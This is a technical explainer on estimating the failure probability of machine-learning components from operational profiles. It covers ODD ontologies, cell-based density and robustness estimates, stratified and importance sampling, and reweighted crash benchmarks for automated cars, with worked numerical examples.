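For a vision system, an engineer can start from the ODD, which lists the relevant conditions but not how often each one occurs. ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying the ODD of an automated driving system, groups conditions under scenery, environment and dynamic elements such as other traffic. A manufacturer can use these headings to declare that a car works in rain up to a certain intensity. The engineer needs another source for how often it rains that hard, because the frequency differs between places such as Bergen and Seville and no general standard could provide it.

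Wiesbrock adds the frequencies with what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. The ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD, their attributes and the possible values of each attribute. Weather, for example, has the attribute wind, which can be strong, moderate, weak or calm. Choosing a value for every attribute defines one demand class, which Wiesbrock calls an abstract test case. The extension assigns a probability to every class.

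Writing these probabilities down directly would be impractical. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each attribute has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. If an attribute with four values depends on three others with four values each, its table needs 192 separate probabilities, and adding a value to any of these attributes means revising the table. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller provides only the overall frequency of each value and a short description of how the attributes depend on each other, and an algorithm fills in the tables.

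### A small weather model

The overall frequencies are easy to obtain. A weather service can report how often it rains heavily over a year, regardless of season or time of day. Winter has a probability of 0.25. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, so the modeller needs only its parameters and the speed at which wind counts as strong. If someone later changes that threshold, the computer can recalculate the probabilities.

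Dependencies take more thought. Wiesbrock's simplest one is that it does not snow in warm weather. Suppose, with invented figures, that it snows in 5% of scenes and the weather is cold in 30%. If the two were independent, 3.5% of scenes would have snow in warm weather and only 1.5% would have snow in the cold. Ruling out warm snow leaves just one possible set of probabilities:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
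|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 25% | 70% | 95% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The Bayesian network can now draw the temperature first. It then adds snow with probability 5/30, or one in six, if the temperature is cold, and never if it is warm. The table also helps check the inputs. If the modeller had entered snow in 40% of scenes and cold weather in 30%, at least 10% of scenes would have to be both snowy and warm, so one of the figures or the rule would be wrong.

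With more values per attribute, many sets of probabilities satisfy the same frequencies and rules, and the algorithm has to choose one. Wiesbrock's example is temperature over the course of a day. The modeller draws a curve $F(t)$ that rises towards midday and falls towards night. The algorithm then looks for the joint distribution $\pi$ of temperature $T$ and time $t$ that keeps both overall frequencies and stays as close to the curve as possible:

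$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{T,t}\pi(T,t)\,|T-F(t)|.$$

This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software can solve. The solution usually makes temperature depend too closely on the time of day, so Wiesbrock adds noise, controlled by $\beta$. The algorithm gives each pair of values a weight of $e^{-\beta d^2}$, where $d$ is how many classes apart they are, then rescales the weights until the overall frequency of each value is right again. Suppose two attributes, such as the height of the sun and visibility, each have two equally common values. With $\beta=1$ they are one class apart in 27% of scenes, and with $\beta=0.1$ in 47.5%, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated.

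The modeller chooses both the curve and $\beta$, and these choices can matter a lot. In the earlier example of rain at dusk, the same overall frequencies allowed a tenfold difference in the failure probability. Wiesbrock notes that a modeller can check these parameters against data, for instance with correlation tests. This check requires records of how often the conditions occur together, and a modeller with plenty of such records has little need for the curve.

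### A railway line

Wiesbrock's larger example is automatic train operation, where a vision system must recognise signals and obstacles. The model starts with the type of line, giving urban lines a probability of 0.1, freight lines 0.4, and regional and high-speed lines the rest. A track has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Left and right turns are equally likely. For length and curvature, the modeller only has to write "linear", and sections then tend to be longer and straighter the closer the line type is to the high-speed end of the list.

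The computer samples a line type and then the sections, which gives an abstract track. The track might have five sections, of which the first is short and curves left and the second is long and almost straight. The computer then picks an exact length and radius at random within each class and joins the sections with curves that tighten gradually. It adds signals, a station, a wood, the weather, and cars on the roads that cross the line. A simulator can turn the result into images. Engineers in the AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to produce prototype tests for an object detection system.

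The frequencies in this example vary widely in quality. Railway institutes can supply the mix of line types and the distribution of curves. The number of sections is uniform "for simplicity", and so are the distributions for the cars. Each car moves at a constant speed for set periods and does not react to anything around it, although Wiesbrock notes that real drivers usually slow down as they approach a crossing. He offers the model as a demonstration and calls these simplifications coarse. But an obstacle detector has to deal with how cars behave near a crossing, so a test without failures on this model would bound the failure probability only for a railway where drivers do not react to crossings or trains.

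### When to stop dividing

A modeller can always divide the classes further, for instance by separating striped cats from spotted ones. Wiesbrock calls his stopping rule from the cats-and-dogs example, an even failure rate within each class, the uniformity hypothesis. To see why evenness matters, write the failure probability as

$$p=\sum_c P(c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c=\sum_{x\in c}P(x\mid c)\,O(x,f(x)),$$

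where $c$ is a class and $r_c$ is the failure rate within it. The model supplies $P(c)$. The step that makes a test case concrete supplies its own version of $P(x\mid c)$, usually by treating all values in a class as equally likely. If the failure rate really is even, this does no harm.

A test that samples evenly from a range can badly misestimate the failure rate if real use is not spread evenly across that range. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, and the computer picks a speed uniformly from that range. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of scenes below 100 km/h and on 1% above. Uniform sampling gives a failure rate of 0.55%. If nine in ten fast trains actually travel above 100 km/h, the true rate is 0.91%, even though the model has the right share of fast trains.

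An assessor cannot easily tell from test results whether the failure rate is even across a class. Suppose 300 tests in the class all pass, half of them below 100 km/h and half above. A system that never fails below that speed and fails on 1% of scenes above it has a 22% chance of producing this result. Dividing the classes further makes the check harder, because each class receives fewer tests. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 classes, so 3,000 tests would provide about three per class. In practice, assessors decide when to stop dividing by judging where the system is likely to behave differently, using knowledge like the engineers' knowledge of the critical temperatures.

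An assessor can depend less on the failure rate being even within each class by filling the class with a random sample of inputs recorded in real use. $P(x\mid c)$ is then right whether or not the failure rate is even. This is Strigini and Littlewood's combination of listed modes and replayed demands. It requires recordings from every class, which are hardest to get for the rare ones.

The class probabilities $P(c)$ are also estimates. Wiesbrock's figure of three dogs to four cats comes from the number of animals in Germany, and it matches the ratio in photographs only if people photograph each dog as often as each cat. The yearly frequency of fog matches the share of train runs in fog only if trains run equally often at all hours. Even with a log of real use, a class that never appears in 1,000 randomly logged scenes could still make up 0.3% of use, by the same rule that bounds the failure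 probability after 1,000 clean tests. A system that always fails on that class would then fail in at least 0.3% of use, three times a limit of 0.1%, and a test built from the log would not reveal those failures.

### Coverage and frequency

Test engineers often instead choose cases to cover as many combinations as possible with few tests. In the most common form of combinatorial testing, every pair of attribute values must appear at least once. Suppose each picture shows either a dog or a cat, with a long or short snout and black or lighter fur. Four pictures can cover every pair, and one of them shows a black dog. Wiesbrock supposes that a third of German dogs are black, so black dogs should make up $\tfrac{3}{7}\times\tfrac{1}{3}$, or one in seven, of the pictures the network sees in Germany. Testing the four pictures is a sensible way to look for errors, but the share that the network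 gets right is not an estimate of its accuracy in Germany.

Wiesbrock reports that in his group's earlier experiments, even rough frequency models did significantly better than combinatorial ones. Wohlin likewise prefers a slightly wrong profile to more coverage testing. The new method is still unproven, however, and Wiesbrock lists an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system, followed by a comparison with conventional methods, as future work.

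Tests chosen for coverage can exercise code that tests drawn from the profile would rarely reach. Code that recovers from a hardware failure, for example, may seldom run, but a failure there may be especially serious. Strigini and Littlewood allow engineers to add hand-picked tests for such cases, provided that they leave those tests out of the count behind the reliability claim. They also suggest a more cautious variant, which counts the hand-picked tests that fail but not the ones that pass.

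## Estimating a profile over images and other high-dimensional inputs

A table of demand classes works when a modeller can name the conditions that matter, such as rain or dusk. But a vision network receives pixels, and its failure probability is an average over pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half would give about $10^{925}$ classes. Wiesbrock's ontology avoids this problem by describing scenes in words and using a simulator to generate the pixels. The alternative is to estimate the distribution of pictures from recordings.

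Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended it to larger images and to vehicles in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Both methods estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input, which is the failure probability $p$ if every wrong label counts as a failure. They use the same weighted sum as for a table of classes, $p=\sum_c P(c)\,r_c$, but $c$ is now a cell, a region of the input space so small that every input in it has the same true label. The assessor has to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell in use, $P(c)$, and how much of the cell the network mislabels, $r_c$.

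### Choosing the size of the cells

The papers' running example is a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. A network learns to sort points on a square into two classes. The assessor must bound the probability that the network misclassifies the next point.

A cell needs a single true label because the assessor will test the network on new points in it, which nobody has labelled. Zhao and colleagues rely on Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that pictures with different labels were always at least $2r$ apart in the image datasets they studied. There, $r$ was three to seven times the size of the disturbances that robustness researchers usually test. If that holds in general, a small enough cell around a picture of a cat contains only pictures of cats. In the Siemens data, the closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Zhao's team divided the square into 250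 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide.

The smallest distance in a sample can only shrink as more data arrive, so this estimate of $r$ is optimistic. In two further synthetic datasets, the smallest distance was 0.0044 in the sparser one and 0.0020 in the denser one. Dong and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate as new labelled data arrive, and dividing the space again if the estimate changes much. If a cell contains both labels, they cautiously assume that the network misclassifies the whole cell.

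### Estimating how often each cell occurs

For $P(c)$, both papers use kernel density estimation. The method places a smooth bump on every recorded input and averages the bumps. With $n$ records $X_1,\dots,X_n$ in $d$ dimensions, the estimated density at $x$ is

$$\hat P(x)=\frac{1}{nh^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_h\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right),$$

where $K_h$ is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. Multiplying the density at the centre of a cell by the cell's volume gives $P(c)$. To see how uncertain the result is, the assessor draws new sets of records from the old ones, with replacement, and repeats the estimate on each set.

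The records don't need labels, so they are much easier to collect than test cases, but they do need to come from real use. Zhao and colleagues assume that they do in their demonstration, and suggest records from earlier products, simulations and expert adjustments as substitutes.

In the Siemens example, the best bandwidth was 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell. An estimate that smooth cannot distinguish a busy cell from a quiet one next to it. Redrawing the records doesn't reveal this error, because every new estimate smooths the data in the same way.

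### Estimating how much of a cell the network gets wrong

The share $r_c$ measures local robustness in its statistical form, which Webb and colleagues (2019) introduced. Estimating it by drawing random points from the cell and counting the errors is impractical when errors are very rare, since an error rate of one in a billion takes billions of draws. Webb and colleagues adapted a technique called multilevel splitting, which scores each point by how close the network is to giving a wrong answer, keeps the tenth of the points closest to an error, and generates new points from those. Each round therefore reaches a region ten times rarer than the last. An error rate of one in a billion takes nine rounds, or about 9,000 points at 1,000 a round, plus the computation needed to generate them.

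The technique can produce very small error rates. Around one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues report $5.85\times10^{-19}$ for an ordinary network and $1.93\times10^{-22}$ for one trained to resist disturbances. (The lower figure is almost exactly $e^{-50}$, so it is probably a limit at which the program stops.) These rates apply to disturbances spread evenly over the cell, which both papers assume. But motion blur or a change in lighting alters many pixels together, and Dong and colleagues agree that an assessor would have to justify the even spread in a safety case. Wang and colleagues' method of learning the disturbances from data, described earlier, could replace this assumption.

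Empty cells, which contain no labelled data, are a bigger problem. The method gives such a cell the label that the network predicts most often there. Suppose the network gets 90% of an empty cell wrong, always with the same wrong label. The method then assigns that label to the cell and estimates an error rate of 10%. If the network predicts that wrong label throughout the cell, the estimate is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this approach fails in regions where the network does worse than random guessing, and they suggest paying people to label more data there.

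### A three-cell example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an input space has only three cells. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Cell | Chance in use, $P(c)$ | Share wrong, $r_c$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.010 ± 0.003 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.200 ± 0.013 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

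The estimated failure probability is 1.32%. Averaging the three error rates equally would have given 7%. To get the variance, Zhao and colleagues treat all the estimates as independent:

$$V[p]=\sum_c \Big(E[r_c]^2\,V[P(c)]+E[P(c)]^2\,V[r_c]+V[P(c)]\,V[r_c]\Big).$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.24% and, assuming normally distributed errors, a 95% upper bound of 1.7%. Over 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often cell C occurs, so more records of use would lower the bound far more than heavier testing of the network in that cell. If C actually makes up 10% of use, with A's share reduced to match, the failure probability is 2.3%, well above the bound.

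Both papers acknowledge that independence is hard to justify. Estimates for neighbouring cells use nearly all the same records, so their errors tend to be positively correlated. If the errors in 1,000 equally important cells were perfectly correlated, the true standard deviation would be about 32 times what the formula gives.

### Results on synthetic points

The papers report these results for the three sets of points:

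| Data | Error on test set | Estimated $p$ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The bounds are implausibly tight, which may be partly due to an error. The papers label some figures as variances, but the bounds follow only if those figures are standard deviations. If the Siemens figure is a variance, the bound would be about 0.88%.

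Even that is half the error on the test set. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the data represent use, as the method assumes, the test error is already an estimate of $p$, and robustness should not make the two estimates differ by a factor of four or ten. Chance may account for some of the gap. More worryingly, the gap may arise because the method treats the network's own predictions as the correct labels in empty cells. Heavy smoothing may also contribute, because points in the Siemens data cluster around the class boundary, where most errors occur, and smoothing moves some of their probability elsewhere.

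### From pixels to a short code

For images, the assessor first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and to rebuild the image from it. The papers use codes of eight numbers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and sixteen for CIFAR-10. The assessor then estimates the density of the codes rather than of the images. The robustness tests still perturb pixels, so in Dong and colleagues' version the assessor rebuilds a clean image from each code and tests the network being assessed on small perturbations of that image.

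Testing every cell is impossible, so Zhao and colleagues tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues instead pick recorded images at random and average the error rates around them, weighting each rate by the image's estimated density. They compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learned from images altered to provoke mistakes.

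| Network | Error on test set | Estimated $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.28% | 9.7% |

In the CIFAR-10 rows, adversarial training nearly doubled test-set error but cut the estimated failure probability by two-thirds, because the ordinary network often failed on slightly perturbed images. Robustness testing can detect such failures when the test set misses them.

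The MNIST figures are less convincing. In an earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues reported 3.65% for an ordinary network with the same training and test errors, which is 77 times the later figure. The network seems to be the same or nearly the same in both papers, so the difference probably comes from the choice of cells and weights.

The weights also appear to count frequency twice. If the recorded pictures come from real use, as Dong and colleagues assume, a random sample already contains more of the common kinds. Suppose 90 pictures in 100 show a common scene that the network gets wrong 1% of the time, and the other ten show a rare scene that it gets wrong 20% of the time. The plain average error rate, 2.9%, is correct. If each picture is weighted by its density, and the density is nine times higher for the common scene, the average falls to 1.2%. Dong and colleagues also compute the plain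 average, but present it as a comparison that treats all inputs as equally likely. For MNIST it was much higher than the weighted average, as would be expected from double counting if the network does best on typical digits.

Neither collection records how people use a digit reader or a photo classifier. According to Zhao, a public dataset is only a proxy until the assessor establishes how it relates to the intended use.

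### Two vehicles and a hospital tool

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipes and oil barrels. Each camera picture contained 196,608 numbers, which the autoencoder reduced to eight. The estimated density was fairly even, so weighting by it made little difference, and adversarial training again lowered the estimated failure probability. Before setting the cell size, they removed pictures with more than one label, so their argument for one true label per cell doesn't apply to a scene with both a pipe and a barrel.

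The ground vehicle was a real robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its network's average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that losing this much accuracy can reduce reliability more than the added robustness improves it. They give the estimates for both vehicles as curves and do not compare them with failures counted in later use.

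In one comparison of a different kind, the method's estimate agreed with an estimate from 100,000 ordinary random samples. The model was a decision tree that helps hospitals assess cancer patients with COVID-19 from 11 measurements. The agreement supports the calculation, at least with 11 inputs, but it cannot confirm the profile, because the random samples also come from an assumed distribution.

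### Objections to the density estimate

Kernel density estimates deteriorate quickly as dimensions are added. By the standard theory, cutting the mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many records in two dimensions, 1,000 times as many in eight and 100,000 times as many in sixteen. Dong and colleagues list learning the profile from sparse data as an unsolved problem, but point out that unlabelled records are easy to collect and that fields such as automated driving have plenty. An assessor with a random sample of records from use does not need to estimate a density, and can instead test around each record and take the plain average. Zhao and colleagues mention this shortcut but call it oversimplified, partly because it assumes that the test set matches real use, though their own demonstration makes the same assumption about its data. Density estimates are more useful when the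 test images come from somewhere else and the assessor has to correct for the difference.

Another objection is that almost all cells go untested. Zhao and colleagues propose testing the most probable cells until they cover, say, 99% of use, and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. This is safe, but it adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, which therefore can't be as low as 0.1%. They also allow the assessor to give the remaining cells the average error rate of the tested ones. That assumes networks are as accurate on unusual inputs as on common ones, which is doubtful.

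The autoencoder adds another difficulty, because what it keeps from an image depends on the images it was trained on. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) checked whether images of the same class get similar codes. On a scale where 1 means that groups of similar codes match the classes perfectly, MNIST scored 0.57, CIFAR-10 scored 0.11 and a dataset of photographed house numbers scored less than 0.02. In the two photographic datasets, a dense region of codes therefore hardly corresponds to a single class.

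Huang and colleagues still conclude that the density may be accurate, because pictures generated from it resembled the training pictures far more closely than pictures generated from evenly spread codes. But this shows only that the density fits the training data. An autoencoder trained without foggy images may give a foggy scene the same code as an ordinary grey one, and the assessor would then count fog as common and well tested. In the underwater case, Dong and colleagues note that the rebuilt pictures keep the objects and blur the "less important background", but that background includes murky water, which could well be what makes the network fail.

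### Operational adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong because of a small disturbance. Finding such inputs helps developers repair a network, but many of them would never occur in use. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for operational adversarial examples, which are those relatively likely to occur in use. The paper excludes deliberate attacks because an attacker's choices are hard to describe with a probability distribution.

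Being operational is a stricter condition than looking natural. A photograph of a dog in a diving mask may be realistic, but mislabelling it barely reduces a network's reliability because such pictures are rare in use. Mislabelling a slightly blurred photograph of a dog on a sofa reduces it far more. The paper is a research plan without experiments. It proposes repeatedly learning the profile, choosing promising starting pictures, searching around them for failures, retraining the network and reassessing it.

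Huang and colleagues carried out much of this plan. They choose pictures by ranking them on estimated density multiplied by a quick indicator of fragility, such as how close the network's output for a picture is to its output for a picture of another class. Across five datasets, the indicators correlated with measured local robustness at 0.56 to 0.79. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best, then searches near the chosen pictures for barely visible changes that cause an error.

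According to Huang and colleagues, retraining on these failures improved overall robustness more than retraining on failures found by rival methods. But they measured the improvement on images drawn from the same estimated density that guided their search, which favours their method. If that density is wrong, the developer will repair the wrong failures. The failures also can't be used to estimate $p$, because they were selected deliberately, like the hand-picked tests that Strigini and Littlewood exclude.

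### Work since 2025

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* lists 15 papers since 2019 that estimate probabilistic robustness. In its table, only the two papers on the cell method use an operational profile. It also describes the step from a network's robustness to a claim about a whole system as an open research question.

Newer tools make it easier to change the input distribution, but they don't supply a distribution of real inputs. *ProCerDCL* (2026) checks whether a network still behaves correctly after software has optimised it for particular hardware. It attaches a named input distribution and oracle to every verdict, and a user can change the distribution by replacing only the sampler. Its experiments use artificial disturbances, such as evenly distributed noise around an image, so an assessor would still have to supply the distribution of real inputs. *Relating System Safety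 and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assigns that task to whoever defines the ODD, and treats a careful description of input probabilities as a key requirement of the definition.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* returns to a short table of classes. It studies language models, and divides their tasks by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. Instead of a single probability for each class, it uses a range. In the standard form of the model it adopts, a class that appears $m$ times in a log of $M$ demands has an estimated probability between

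$$\frac{m}{M+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m+s}{M+s},$$

where $s$ sets how much weight the assessor's unknown prior beliefs receive. With $s=2$, a class missing from a log of 1,000 demands gets a range from zero to 0.2%. A kernel estimate would give the same class a single figure, determined largely by the bandwidth.

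## Sampling away from the profile and correcting with weights

An assessor who has an operational profile can draw every test from it, but this often wastes most of the effort. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested a digit reader that is right 99% of the time. When they used few tests per sample, 18 of their 30 random samples contained no failure. Labels can also be hard to obtain. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, imagine a hospital that wants to check a bought-in network on its own patients' scans, where confirming a label may take a biopsy. And many assessors already have a labelled test set collected for another purpose. In each case the assessor uses a test distribution known to differ from the profile and has to correct for the difference.

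### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into classes, or strata, and fixes how many tests to draw at random from each. If class $c$ has probability $P(c)$ in use and $s_c$ of its $n_c$ tests fail, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\sum_c P(c)\,\frac{s_c}{n_c}.$$

Each fraction is right on average for its class, so the sum is right on average for the profile, however the assessor splits the tests. The split affects only the precision. Jerzy Neyman showed that precision is highest when $n_c$ is proportional to $P(c)\sqrt{r_c(1-r_c)}$, where $r_c$ is the failure rate in class $c$.

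Suppose fog occurs in 2% of scenes, and a network fails on 20% of foggy scenes and 0.1% of the others. A random sample of 10,000 scenes would contain about 200 with fog. Neyman's rule would raise that to about 2,050, making the estimate as precise as one from 32,600 random tests. The rule depends on the failure rates that the test is meant to measure, so the assessor has to guess them. With a bad guess, the assessor needs more labels to reach the same precision, but the estimate is still unbiased.

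### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each input its own probability of selection, $Q(x)$, which can be higher for inputs that look likely to fail. The assessor then weights each result by the density ratio $w(x)=P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,O(x_i,f(x_i)).$$

A failure on an input that the test made ten times too common counts for a tenth. The estimate is right on average because $Q$ cancels:

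$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,O(x,f(x))=\sum_x P(x)\,O(x,f(x))=p.$$

The test distribution must give a nonzero probability to every input that can occur in use, as the earlier example of missing night images showed. If 3% of use is in snow and the test has no snow, an assessor who knows $P$ and $Q$ exactly can notice the gap, because the weights average about 0.97 instead of 1. Some testers divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this version, the Hájek estimator, as adding a little bias but greatly reducing variance. Using it also hides the missing snow, because it amounts to assuming that the network fails in snow as often as elsewhere.

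The assessor needs to know $Q$ as well as $P$. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that human graders often see a conversation with a deployed system because a user complained or a filter flagged it. Nobody knows the probability that such a conversation is selected. In the paper's experiment on conversations graded by users, a larger sample did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

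### Effective sample size

When a few tests carry large weights, the result depends mostly on those tests. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a test set has 9,900 daytime pictures and 100 night pictures, but half of real use is at night. Each night picture gets a weight of 50 and each daytime picture about 0.505. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 252,500, so the effective sample size is 396. The 10,000 weighted tests give an estimate about as precise as 396 tests drawn from the profile would.

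The formula uses only the weights, not the location of the failures, so it undervalues a test that deliberately concentrates on difficult inputs. The fog test has an effective sample size of about 8,300 by this formula, although it is as informative as 32,600 random tests. The formula is more reliable when the test set's mix is unrelated to where the network fails.

If every test passes, each verdict $O$ is zero, so the estimate is zero for any weights and therefore for any profile. The upper bound does depend on the mix, and calculating it from the effective sample size can make it too low. Dividing three by the effective sample size of 396 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.76%, but a network that fails on 2% of night pictures, and so on 1% of use, would pass all 10,000 tests 13% of the time, more than the 5% such a bound allows.

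### Using the network's own signals

To oversample likely failures, an assessor has to predict where they are. Clues include a neural network's confidence in each answer. Dong and colleagues knew of only two earlier works that explicitly used an operational profile to test machine-learning components. Both use such clues to choose a few inputs to label from a large unlabelled pool collected in real use.

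The first is by Li and colleagues. The simpler of their two designs sorts the pool by confidence. The 80% of inputs with the highest confidence receive 20% of the tests, and the next 10% and the last 10% receive 40% each. On three networks that read digits and had sound training data, this cut the variance of the estimate to between 20% and 38% of that from random sampling. When Li and colleagues trained networks on data with two digits' labels swapped, such as 0 and 8, the networks were often confidently wrong, and the variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that from random sampling. The weights account for most of this increase, because the same split would multiply the variance by 3.25 if confidence were unrelated to failure.

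Their preferred design uses the network's last hidden layer, whose outputs describe each input just before the network decides. The method divides each neuron's range into 20 sections and looks for a small set of inputs that fills the sections in the same proportions as the pool. It starts with 30 random inputs, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that most improves the match. The estimate is the plain average over the chosen inputs. In 20 experiments with digits, steering angles and photographs, some with blocked cameras or altered lighting, the estimate's variance was between 37.5% and 70.8% of random sampling's. The method therefore needs roughly half as many labels for the same precision, though the reduction is only about 30% for the most accurate digit reader.

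When Guerriero and colleagues tried this method on their own 99%-accurate digit reader, the method's average estimates were poor with up to 200 tests. One possible reason is that the search gives inputs unequal chances of selection, which a plain average does not correct for.

Guerriero and colleagues' own method, DeepEST, favors inputs on which the network is likely to fail and corrects the estimate for this bias. It picks the first input at random. After that, it follows the network's signals four times in five and picks at random otherwise, so every remaining input always has some chance of selection. The signals are low confidence, distance from the training data, or a combination of the two. The estimator divides each new failure by the input's chance of selection. The table gives average results for 200 labels. Precision is relative to random sampling, so 2 means half the mean squared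 error.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combined | Precision: confidence | Precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, digits | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
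| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

In all five experiments, sampling guided by confidence found the most failures but gave less precise estimates than random sampling. The combined signal gave better estimates than random sampling in three experiments and worse ones in two. DeepEST is clearly useful to a developer who wants failures to learn from, but the case for it is much weaker for an assessor who only needs a failure probability.

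### Later tests of the idea

*DeepSample* (2024) added five sampling techniques with the same two aims. Asgari and colleagues then compared 13 strategies on 17 language models that classify code. With 200 labels, DeepEST again found more failures than random sampling on most tasks and signals, but the typical error of its estimates was usually two to three times as large. The best estimates came from two stratified designs that group inputs by a risk score and sample at random within each group. On the task of detecting security flaws, the better design had an error of 2.8 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the signal, against 3.4 for random sampling, but it found no more failures.

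*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models that write out their answers. It tests two adaptations of a weighting method that Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2021 and Berrada and colleagues extended to language models in 2025. The method uses a smaller model to predict which questions are hard and samples those with higher probability. Neither adaptation beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. If the smaller model predicts that a question is easy but the larger model fails on it, the test rarely selects that question, and when it does, the result gets a very large weight.

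Their alternative also uses the small model, but only to sort the questions into strata. The model answers each question ten times, and the method divides the questions into five strata by how much the answers vary. It assigns somewhat more labels to strata where it expects mixed results, then samples at random within each. The weights depend only on the sizes of the strata, so a wrong prediction cannot inflate them without limit. A smoothing term also keeps the sampling rate in any stratum within a factor of about 1.7 of the rate in any other. The method saved between 15% and 28% of the labels, 22.9% on average.

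These savings are modest compared with those in the fog example, where the assessor knew exactly which scenes were difficult. They also apply to estimating accuracy on the pool, which in all of these experiments was a public benchmark and so only a proxy for real use.

### Re-weighting old test results

Wiesbrock applies weights to existing tests, such as those a developer chose to cover combinations of conditions. The assessor sorts these tests into classes by their labels and calculates the share in each, $P_{\text{old}}(c)$. The ODD model described earlier gives the probability that each class occurs in use, $P_{\text{ODD}}(c)$. If the model has finer classes than the labels do, the assessor adds up the probabilities of the fine classes that share a label. Each existing test result then gets the weight $P_{\text{ODD}}(c)/P_{\text{old}}(c)$.

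Again, every class with a non-negligible share of use needs some old tests. Sometimes the old labels are too coarse, and the assessor has to add new ones, such as the length of a dog's snout. Wiesbrock considers this easier than collecting new representative data.

He also warns that re-weighting changes the statistical significance of the results. In the cats-and-dogs example, weighting for the German mix reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 pictures each to about 450 for Tester 1 and 290 for Tester 2.

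### Crash benchmarks for automated cars

The same problem arises when comparing automated cars with human drivers, but here the weights are applied to the human benchmark. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city centre and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. An automated taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate weighted to the same mix, which is 4.8. If the fleet crashes 2.4 times per million miles, its rate is 14% below the overall human rate and 50% below the reweighted one.

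*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could tailor its human benchmarks to different ODDs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews later comparisons. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks from the literature predict. Another comparison from 2024, which used insurance claims and calibrated the human benchmark by zip code, also found substantial reductions.

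The choice of roads could considerably change the size of Waymo's lead. If people on Waymo's routes crashed 30% less often than the benchmark assumes, the 55% reduction would shrink to 36% and the 80% reduction to 71%. If they crashed 30% more often, the reductions would grow to 65% and 85%. Waymo's cars would still be ahead in either case.

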